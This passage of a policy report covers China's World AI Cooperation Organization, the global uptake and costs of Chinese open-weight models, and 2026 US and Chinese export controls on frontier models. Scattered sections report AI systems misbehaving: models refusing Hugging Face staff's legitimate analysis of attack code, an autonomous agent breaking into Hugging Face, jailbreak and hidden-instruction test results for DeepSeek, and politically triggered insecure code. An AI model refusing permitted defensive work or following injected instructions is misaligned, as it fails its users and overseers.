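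Members pay annual contributions, which the Council will base on the ten classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, plus its extra class for the least developed countries. WAICO can also earn revenue from its projects. It may accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organization's aims. A Chinese cloud company could therefore help pay for the organization that matches buyers with suppliers. The Council will need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because the agreement leaves most of the financial detail for later.

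Paying the contribution is the clearest duty Magliveras identifies. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must settle what it owes. He describes no obligation to buy Chinese technology, adopt a particular standard or stay out of American groups. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), China's state news agency, 新华社, also promises on Beijing's behalf that joining will not affect members' cooperation with third parties or put "unnecessary" limits on their AI development.

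It is less clear who would decide what is necessary. Magliveras thinks the Council might one day issue binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty. If it could do so by a two-thirds vote, a government might be bound by rules it had opposed. For now this is only a possibility, and a government worried about it could leave.

The agreement opens membership to every state and sets no entry criteria, but the Council must approve each application. In practice, Taiwan, an observer in Pax Silica, cannot join because China does not recognise it as a state.

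Some scholars had hoped for a much stronger body. Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, published a proposal to model WAICO on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The organization that governments signed up to can work on common standards, but Magliveras describes no inspectors or penalties.

### Why the first ratifications matter

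Signing the agreement shows that a government intends to join. The agreement binds a government only after that government has ratified it, usually through its parliament, and the agreement has entered into force. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said China had been the first to ratify.

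The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so at least two other governments had to ratify it. It is unclear whether any had done so by early December. In August, SESEC reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance, and in November the Foreign Ministry was still talking about getting the organization operating. It had not announced a budget, a head of the Secretariat or the size of members' contributions.

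The low threshold should help WAICO to start quickly, but Magliveras worries about what would happen if it started with only three members. Two of them would make a quorum, and he argues that one government could then decide alone. That seems slightly wrong, because two thirds of two votes rounds up to two. One vote would be enough only if the other government abstained and the Council did not count abstentions. (He makes a similar slip with 29 members, where the smallest winning vote is 14, not 13.)

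But his broader concern is sound. The first few members, which will include China, could write the rules of procedure, choose the chairperson and decide how much everyone pays before most signatories have a vote. Governments that signed mainly to please Beijing can wait, but any that want to shape the organization have a good reason to ratify early.

### Courses held and places promised

China began its diplomatic push on AI training at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity building, meaning the training, equipment and advice that help a country use and develop AI itself. The resolution is not binding, but it put capacity building on the agenda in China's preferred terms. Basu notes that it linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty.

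China added a capacity-building action plan and a Group of Friends, the UN's usual name for an informal group of governments that promote a cause. The group, which China and Zambia co-chair, includes about 80 countries and UN bodies, according to Basu, and holds seminars and other events. China also seeks support for these efforts in other organizations. GMT8 Press (2025) carried a statement in which the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, welcomed the UN resolution, the action plan and the Group of Friends.

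Xi expanded the offer at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over the next five years, according to Caixin Global. It will also work with six regional groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the Arab League, to open centres for applying AI. In 30 countries, it will install Mazu, its AI system for warning of dangerous weather.

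| Part of the offer | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Seminars and workshops, including those of the Group of Friends | Held |
| China-BRICS AI centre in Shanghai, for the BRICS group of emerging economies | Set up in January 2025 |
| China-Laos AI innovation centre | Set up, with little known about its results |
| 5,000 training places | Pledged in July 2026, over five years |
| Centres with six regional groups | Pledged in July 2026 |
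| Mazu weather warnings in 30 countries | Pledged in July 2026 |
| WAICO's service for matching buyers and suppliers | Planned |

The training pledge works out at 1,000 places a year. If China gave them all to the other 37 WAICO members, each would get about 27. If it spread them across roughly 130 developing countries, each would get fewer than eight. Training 27 officials a year would help a regulator in Lesotho considerably but would have very little effect on Indonesia's workforce. The pledge's value also depends on what counts as a "place", which could be anything from a two-week seminar to a master's degree.

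The weather system may be the easiest promise to check, because a country either has it running or doesn't. Seminars are the part of the offer that China has most clearly delivered, but they are harder to judge because attendance figures alone would not show whether a ministry went on to use AI better.

China's offer largely leaves out computing power. At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries, Caixin Global reported. Chinese companies partly meet the first request by publishing models that anyone can download. But none of Xi's main pledges would give partners the chips to run them, and China itself is short of advanced chips. The largest investments announced at the conference were in China. Companies signed agreements for 32 AI projects worth 40.9 billion yuan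 (about $6 billion), all in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

WAICO could eventually make the offer easier to use. A small country now has to deal separately with Chinese ministries, universities and companies, and a working Secretariat could give it one place to ask for help. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), is more doubtful. In CEIAS's collection of expert comments, *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), she says WAICO looks mostly like a way to group work China already does with individual countries.

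### Development first, and a vote for everyone

China's case for WAICO starts with the claim that developing countries have far too little representation in AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper 经济日报, makes this claim and adds that governance is slow and fragmented while AI is advancing quickly. Xi told the conference that WAICO answered a call from the Global South. He warned against a "new historical injustice in AI" and said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

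The complaint about representation is fair. The G7 admits only rich countries, and Pax Silica has never published admission rules. Most of WAICO's members have had little say in any group that discusses AI rules. In WAICO's Council, Lesotho's vote would count as much as China's, but Lesotho would have much less influence, because China hosts the organization, will probably pay one of the largest contributions and has most of the technology that other members want.

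China also treats access to AI as part of governance. A government that has hardly any AI may reasonably see being left behind as a larger risk than what a powerful model might do, which is where many Western discussions of AI risk begin. TNW reported that at a UN meeting shortly before the signing, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good.

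In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others. A downloadable model comes close, since Kenya can use a copy without leaving less for Senegal. But someone has to pay for each training place and each unit of computing power, and decide who gets it. China's generosity is therefore easiest to believe for downloadable models, which cost it the least to share.

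The US has strengthened China's case. Blablová points to the confusing and rapidly changing American rules on who could use Anthropic's models, and thinks China might look like the steadier partner. A government that relies on China would still be exposed to Chinese decisions, as buyers of rare earths were in 2025.

### António Guterres in Shanghai

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony, and China has made good use of his presence. At the conference the next day, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that every nation needed "a seat at the table".

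Guterres gave WAICO a friendly welcome, which suggests that he did not regard it as a threat to the UN. His remarks had no legal effect. He did not sign the agreement, and WAICO remains outside the UN system. A secretary-general cannot commit the UN's member states to supporting an organization by attending its launch.

Much of his speech was about things that WAICO does not yet provide. Caixin Global reported that he praised China's open-source models but also asked for affordable computing and for standards that countries would all recognise. Those standards would be based on international law and would cover how to test models, identify risks and decide who is liable for harm. He also said that the UN would soon propose its own fund for AI development, and that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for capacity building.

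### Chinese standards and Chinese suppliers

Critics worry most about the influence that WAICO could gain through routine work. Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argues in the CEIAS collection that institutions matter because they bring governments together, train officials and set technical standards. Over time, these activities shape what people accept as good practice. WAICO's members could carry Chinese approaches into organizations that are already influential, without WAICO having to replace any of them.

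This could happen through technical standards. Suppose the Council recommends a format for medical records that Chinese hospital software already uses, and Zambia's health ministry, which has few engineers to write its own, copies the recommendation into its next tender. Zambia would not be forced to buy from China, and it would benefit from a common format, but Chinese companies could bid immediately while a Brazilian or French rival would first have to redesign its product.

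The matching service could have a similar effect even if its staff were impartial. China is by far the strongest AI producer among the members, so a country that asked for a system to detect crop disease would probably receive mostly Chinese offers. Blablová expects WAICO to open channels for Chinese AI in this way and give Beijing a regular group of supporters at the UN. She thinks Chinese norms are more likely to spread through infrastructure and models than through documents.

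Chinese officials put training first among WAICO's functions. But the RCC, which coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, begins its list of those functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) with harmonising technical standards.

Basu's criticism is more political. He expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among members before UN negotiations, and sees this as part of an effort to spread a view of AI governance that puts state control above individual rights. He notes that a Chinese language model might censor material about the right to protest wherever someone installs it. Caster calls Serbia's decision to join a wake-up call for Europe.

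The membership only partly fits this picture. Russia, Belarus and Iran probably want a more state-centred approach, but Brazil, South Africa and Kenya are democracies with their own debates about rights and technology. Basu himself doubts that the Global South will adopt China's vision in full. Since his essay, many governments have signed up to a Chinese institution, but that doesn't mean they share China's politics, especially when joining requires so little of them.

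WAICO could also make AI safer for many users if it persuaded Chinese developers to test their models more strictly before other members adopted them. Studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into breaking their own rules than comparable Western ones, according to Blablová.

A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's land and people, SESEC reported. The population share is closer to 40%, and more than two fifths of those people live in China. SESEC also points out that most members have limited technical ability. That makes all of the questions above harder, because these members would struggle to examine a Chinese proposal in detail or draft a rival one. Training could help over time, although many of the officials who went on to judge China's proposals would have learned the subject from Chinese teachers.

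## Chinese open-weight models outside China

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, at the same Shanghai conference and on the same day that Xi announced WAICO. The open-weight model rivalled the leading American systems on several tests, and shares in American and South Korean chipmakers fell sharply. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) points out that publishing weights suits Xi's talk of AI as a public good, though the practice didn't necessarily start as a diplomatic plan. Anyone can download these models without joining an organization or waiting for a training place.

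### How widely people use them

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, an American website where developers share models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of about 1,500 language models there. It also counts derivatives, the new models that developers make by training an existing one further. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. OpenRouter measures this traffic in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the US research institute RAND, estimates visits to chatbot websites in 135 countries.

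| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| New derivatives on Hugging Face | February 2026 | 70% | About 26% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | 5–11 October 2026 | At least 50% | At least 11% |
| Visits to chatbot websites | August 2025 | At most about 7% | About 93% |

These results are compatible because most people who use a chatbot in a browser choose an American one, while developers who build their own products increasingly start from Chinese open-weight models.

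Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for more than four fifths of the Chinese total, so the lead is largely due to one company. The size of the lead depends on which models a study includes. Hugging Face's spring report gave China 41% of a year's downloads and the United States 36.5%, according to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*.

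Alibaba's August claim that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads needs more care, because Hugging Face had just counted 2.045 billion for 2026. Hugging Face's figure, reported in TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*, was still far ahead of Google's 418 million and Meta's 227 million. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), an article from China's trade-promotion council, attributes the difference to other platforms, including Alibaba's own ModelScope.

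A download is any request for a model file. Automated software tests can fetch the same file thousands of times, while a bank that copies a model once and uses it for a million customers adds one download. The studies sort downloads by the developer's country, not the user's, so the counts include downloads by people in China. The counts also reflect small models much more than famous ones. Models with fewer than a billion parameters (another word for weights) account for 83% of all downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

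**Derivative models** are better evidence that somebody has built something. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models based on Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 based on Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen. In South Korea, a founding member of Pax Silica, accounts published 1,845 models between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% started from Chinese models, 35.9% from American ones and 14.9% from Korean ones. The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) takes these figures from Korean press reports of a study by the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea. Many derivatives have hardly any users, however. About 86% of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, The AI Wire reports.

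**API traffic.** In the week Chu describes, Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and American models 19 trillion. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone processed 41 trillion. Total traffic was 172 trillion, which leaves about 66 trillion attributed to neither country. Models from other countries are unlikely to account for that much, so the national figures probably cover only the models at the top of the ranking.

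OpenRouter also attracts developers who compare prices. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those purchases do not appear in OpenRouter's data. Token counts also do not measure revenue, in which Chinese developers still trail their American rivals, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026).

**Users by country.** Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek use was two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions, and low in North America and Europe. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, uses anonymised data from its own products and adjusts for other devices and mobile use (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The method is probably weakest where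 most people go online by phone.

Wang and Siler-Evans found a similar pattern in web visits to chatbots. The Chinese share rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but was at most 7% by August. Chinese chatbots passed 10% of visits in 30 countries and 20% in 11, with the largest gains in developing countries and those close to China. Web visits don't count organizations that download a model and run it privately (Conversable Economist, 2026).

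The Microsoft and RAND figures are therefore weak evidence of how widely open weights are used, because DeepSeek's free chatbot runs on the company's own servers rather than on a downloaded copy of the model.

### Three months behind, or ten

The best open-weight models are close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days later open-weight models reached the same scores as closed models. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model.

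Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, also ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models, followed by Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In another version of its ranking, a smaller model from the American company Thinking Machines comes fourth.

Epoch AI gives a slightly longer lag, averaging four months since January 2026, and compares it to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the top four models on Artificial Analysis' index were closed and the next four were open.

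The gap may be wider on private tests, which developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Questions from public tests can end up in training data, which raises a model's score without making it more useful. The gap also varies by skill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells closed models, but it also has unusually good information about what those models can do.

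How much the lag matters depends on the job. In Mozilla's comparison, both open and closed models could handle software tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. At first, only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, but open models caught up about four months later. A company that gives AI agents long programming jobs would notice that difference, but a clinic that translates leaflets probably wouldn't.

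### What a month's text costs

Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American rivals, according to Wang and Siler-Evans. The difference matters to organizations that pay for every request, but most people never see it because the basic versions of chatbots are free. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that a cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

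Suppose a ministry wants a model to read 1 billion tokens of letters and records a month, which is about 750 million English words, or 1.5 million pages. MiMo-V2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, costs $0.14 per million input tokens on OpenRouter, according to Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026*. The American prices below are rough estimates, not list prices, calculated by applying the ratios from RAND and Krikorian to the MiMo-V2.5 price. The last row assumes a server with eight AI chips rents for $20 an hour.

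| Option | Cost per month |
|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 through a hosting company | $140 |
| American model at four to six times the price | $560–840 |
| Frontier model at 50 times the price | $7,000 |
| The ministry's own rented server | $14,600 |

The model's output would cost extra. Text in Lao or Amharic would usually cost more than the same text in English, because models split these languages into more tokens per word.

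Running the model locally is the most expensive choice at this volume. The server would become cheaper than the frontier model at about 2.1 billion tokens a month. To beat the hosting company's price for MiMo-V2.5, it would have to process more than 100 billion tokens a month, which may be more than one server can handle. So a ministry that wants to save money should usually pay another company to run an open model, and host one locally if it wants control.

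The savings are also smaller for the most capable open models. Mozilla calculated that the best one cost 60% as much as the leading closed model in September and 30% as much as Anthropic's Fable 5.

Revolut, a British financial technology firm, has reported savings in the range these ratios suggest. It replaced coding assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic with Z.ai's open GLM models for about 2,000 engineers. Its head of AI infrastructure told Xinhua that the cost of its AI requests fell by almost 90% and average coding time by about 60%. These are the company's own figures, and the time saving may partly reflect other changes.

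### Keeping data, adding languages, avoiding the off-switch

Buyers in rich countries also want to keep their data at home. Xinhua cites an Agence France-Presse report that European companies like Chinese models for their price and because they can run them on their own servers. Orange, Renault and Siemens have said publicly that they use models such as DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American or European ones.

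Open weights also make it cheaper to support a language that large companies neglect. A developer can take a model that already handles grammar, arithmetic and several languages, and continue training it on local newspapers, laws and recorded conversations. This takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch. Chinese models used to support fewer languages than American ones but have largely closed that gap, according to Wang and Siler-Evans, so they are better starting points than before.

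Users of closed models also risk losing access, as foreign users of Anthropic's newest models did in June 2026. They can also be blocked from particular tasks. After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models refused because of their safety rules. The AI Wire reports that the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines.

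### Laos, Africa and Cuba

Laos, a founding member of WAICO, is building a national language model with Chinese help. Li Dahai, chief executive of ModelBest, a Beijing company that publishes small open models, told Xinhua that his company is training the model with other Chinese partners. He argued that countries with little computing power and few specialists can have a model suited to their own language, data and regulations without training one with hundreds of billions of parameters from scratch.

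That is an advantage for a country of Laos' size. But the account comes from the supplier, and it leaves out who will hold the finished weights and where the model will run, which determine whether Laos gets the control that open weights can provide. It also leaves out whether Lao engineers are learning to train the model, which determines whether Laos can produce the next version without ModelBest.

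In Africa, DeepSeek has spread mostly as a free service. Huawei and other partners promoted it and built it into telecom companies' services, according to Microsoft. In many places where it was popular, it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei, according to a report carried by ClickOrlando (2026). Users don't need a credit card, which American companies require for their paid versions.

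African developers have more options than these user figures suggest. They use Chinese models, Meta's Llama and small models made in Africa, such as Masakhane and South Africa's InkubaLM, according to the Financial Times' *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (2026).

American AI companies restrict their services in Cuba, so DeepSeek's 49% share there owes a lot to the lack of competition. Few Cubans use AI, so this is a large share of a small market. In Belarus and Russia too, American restrictions gave DeepSeek an opening that did not depend on the quality of its models.

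### Do cheap models bring Chinese infrastructure with them?

Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, calls the spread of these models another example of "the Huawei strategy". Huawei won telecom contracts around the world by selling cheap equipment, and governments that later wanted to remove it found it slow and expensive to replace a national network. Weinstein argues that China can offer AI models together with the infrastructure they run on, free or at a much lower cost. She told a panel reported by Axios that the Global South could end up with a "Huawei model on steroids", with countries dependent on Chinese systems that do not work with American ones.

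Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. A company that starts with the free model may then store its data with Alibaba, use its tools and train staff on them. Alibaba has also said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models, according to TNW.

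The comparison with Huawei is weaker for the models themselves. A telephone mast is expensive and fixed in place, whereas a model is a file that can run on chips from many manufacturers. Most open models still run on Nvidia hardware, according to daily.dev. Fireworks AI, a Californian company, hosts Chinese models for large businesses outside China and has more than $1 billion in annualized revenue, an investor told Yicai Global. When a customer pays Fireworks to run Qwen, the infrastructure revenue goes to a US company.

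Developers also switch models quickly. Meta's Llama was the most popular base for new derivatives in August 2024, with 44% of them, but its share had fallen to 11% by February 2026. Lambert and Brand found that Llama's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% to nothing in a year. Before Llama, the default was a model from Mistral, a French company. Qwen could lose its position just as fast if a better model appeared.

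A ministry is slower to switch models than a start-up, though. It may have signed a five-year cloud contract, connected the model to its case files and lost the one engineer who understood the system. The dependence comes mainly from these arrangements, and much less from the weights. A government can limit it by keeping its own copy of the data it used to adapt the model, writing its own tests, and making sure the surrounding software can work with other models. It could then move from Qwen to Llama without starting again. Laos would find this difficult if ModelBest did all the work.

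In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, García-Herrero (2026) asks which layers of the AI stack governments can divide into blocs. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, and Pax Silica's members control the main chokepoints. But enforcing a ban on published weights would mean policing every developer who has a copy.

García-Herrero argues that closing off the American models would not solve this because of distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation leaves almost no trace, so a developer abroad can copy some of a closed model's abilities without having its weights. She therefore expects an asymmetric split, in which hardware divides into two camps but software continues to cross between them.

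She is right about models that are already public, but running a large one still takes many advanced chips, so export controls on hardware limit how much anyone can do with open software. The controls can also work against the United States. If American licence rules keep Nvidia servers out of Indonesia or Thailand for long, Qwen on Alibaba's cloud or DeepSeek on Huawei chips will look more attractive, and the package Weinstein fears would become more common.

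Other countries could also stop getting new versions, because Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to China's best models. Models are improving so quickly that the version a country already had would be outdated within a year.

### Censorship and security flaws

Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit the use of DeepSeek because of alleged security risks, and Microsoft has banned its employees from using it, ClickOrlando reported. The concerns are partly about DeepSeek's app, which sends users' data to China. Running a downloaded copy of the model avoids that problem, but the copy retains any bias or weakness in the weights.

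The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the most detailed official tests in September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with American ones. Under a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre also tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, by hiding hostile instructions in the material they were working on. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average twelve times more likely to follow them than agents built on the American models.

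The centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The centre belongs to a government that is promoting American AI, and it tested, among other things, whether models followed Beijing's line, so readers can't assume its report is neutral. But other laboratories can check its results on jailbreaks and hostile instructions, which would worry any ministry planning to let an agent read the public's emails.

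In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a subject that Beijing considers sensitive. Normally, 19% of the code it wrote had serious security flaws, but mentioning a sensitive subject sometimes raised that rate by about half. For example, it reached 27% when CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so hosting the model locally would not have prevented this. The company thought the effect was more likely to be an accidental result of political training than deliberate sabotage.

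Users can correct some of this bias by retraining a model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But retraining takes skill, and users have to know about a bias before they can remove it. They usually can't look for its origin in the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data.

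DeepSeek has since replaced all the models in these tests, and results for one company's models may not apply to Qwen, Kimi or GLM. An organization choosing a model in 2026 would need to test the exact version it planned to use, in its own language and with its own kinds of request. Such testing is difficult for the countries with the fewest specialists, which often have the most to gain from a free model.

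### American open weights

American companies have started to compete again in open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in years, in August 2025, and Meta and Nvidia released new open models in the summer of 2026. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models in the first months of 2026, according to The AI Wire. Both companies benefit from free models because they sell the chips needed to run them.

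Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with the usual number for models of its size and age. The larger gpt-oss model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had about 17 to 20 times the usual number, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than usual. Chinese companies' overall lead therefore does not mean that developers prefer Chinese models of every size. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* also finds that few people have adopted models from newer Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

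The United States is weaker in very large open models. The AI Wire reports that in almost every month of 2026 the largest Chinese release was bigger than any American one, and that most American releases with more than 100 billion parameters were built from Chinese models. A foreign government that chose one of these American models to avoid Chinese technology would still be using a model derived from Chinese weights, along with any flaws the American developer had not found.

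In a second RAND study, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue that Washington should support open models more strongly, adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn their money from models that customers can't download, which gives them good commercial reasons to keep their best work closed. The most capable American open models will therefore probably continue to come from companies that sell something else, such as chips or cloud computing.

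## Export controls on frontier models in Washington and Beijing

In 2026 the US and Chinese governments moved to apply export controls to AI models as well as to the chips that run them. In June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, and it lifted the ban 18 days later. In October China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed licences for exporting the country's most advanced AI technology, including the weights of its largest models. A country that depends on foreign models could therefore lose the use of American models or access to the weights and technology behind China's most advanced ones.

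### The letter to Anthropic

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury and two security agencies to design a voluntary framework for cooperating with developers on frontier models, according to the trade publication Compliance Week. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", access to either of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

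The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In principle, American citizens, permanent residents and companies could keep using both models. But Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The government's stated reason was national security. Press reports said that an American company had warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone using it could have the models look for unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown accepts that this gave officials grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

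Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export. The text became public only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. The letter cited a provision of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a separate provision covering exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter never specified which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

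### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Foreign customers used Fable through an API, so Anthropic never sent them the weights. The legal dispute was about whether giving API access counts as an export.

American rules treat some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat that as an export to the engineer's home country. But the company has to "release" the technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone was not a release. Mayer Brown says the order went against BIS's earlier advice on cloud services. It also reads the Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress, as a sign that BIS lacked power over remote access.

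Commerce's best argument is probably distillation. If a rival can reproduce part of a model's ability by training on its answers, selling access hands over some of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of effort, and the rules on foreigners inside the United States still exempt finished programs. That answers the legal question well but is less reassuring as policy, because a distilled model can be just as useful to a rival whether or not the law calls it an export.

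The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another approach, under which a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. The letter instead restricted the models as a whole, so a request to translate a recipe needed a licence just as a request for attack code did.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government withdrew the order a week later, which made the case much less urgent. By then, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the order had made developers and their customers worry about how readily Washington would intervene in their business.

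### A staggered return, and a staggered launch

The Commerce Department restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed blocked, but on 30 June Commerce ended the order for both models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

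The Pax Silica declaration also uses the phrase "trusted partners" in its line on access to AI technology. In the June letter, the phrase meant American organizations. Japan and the UK had belonged to Pax Silica for six months, but the original order treated a bank in Tokyo or London the same as one in Shanghai.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a similar obstacle, though without a licence requirement. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that government concerns forced the company to release it in stages. Mayer Brown describes a second, unnamed developer that showed its new models to the government before launch and then, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability within weeks. For a customer abroad, the result was much the same as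 under a formal control, because the government had influenced who got the newest model first.

### What the EU and the UAE asked for

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, while both Anthropic models were still blocked, and did not make access to them a condition of signing. On 1 July its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about Mythos and could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU hoped to get Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for giving selected organizations access to the model. Anthropic had said it would add 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program.

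Regnier also repeated that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". The EU was asking an American company for a model that the American government could withdraw, while insisting on its right to regulate that company. Both positions make sense, since defending European networks may require the best available cyber model. But the request also shows that the EU could do little for itself if it was refused.

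Omran Sharaf of the UAE, which was already a member, wanted trusted partners to help design the controls so that everyone applied similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". He also told Axios that the United States needed its technology deployed around the world to keep its economic position. A say in the rules could protect the UAE better than an exemption that Washington might later cancel.

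Neither reaction was a break with Washington. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI developer Cohere, described governments as joining Pax Silica, working with American suppliers where they could and building "around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in this view because it sells an alternative to the large American developers. The reason to look for alternatives remained after the order was lifted, because Commerce kept the power to restrict access again.

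### What Announcement No. 48 proposes

China also began by talking to its companies in private. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign downloads of their model weights and transfers of training data, while letting foreigners use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Officials also wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring Chinese start-ups.

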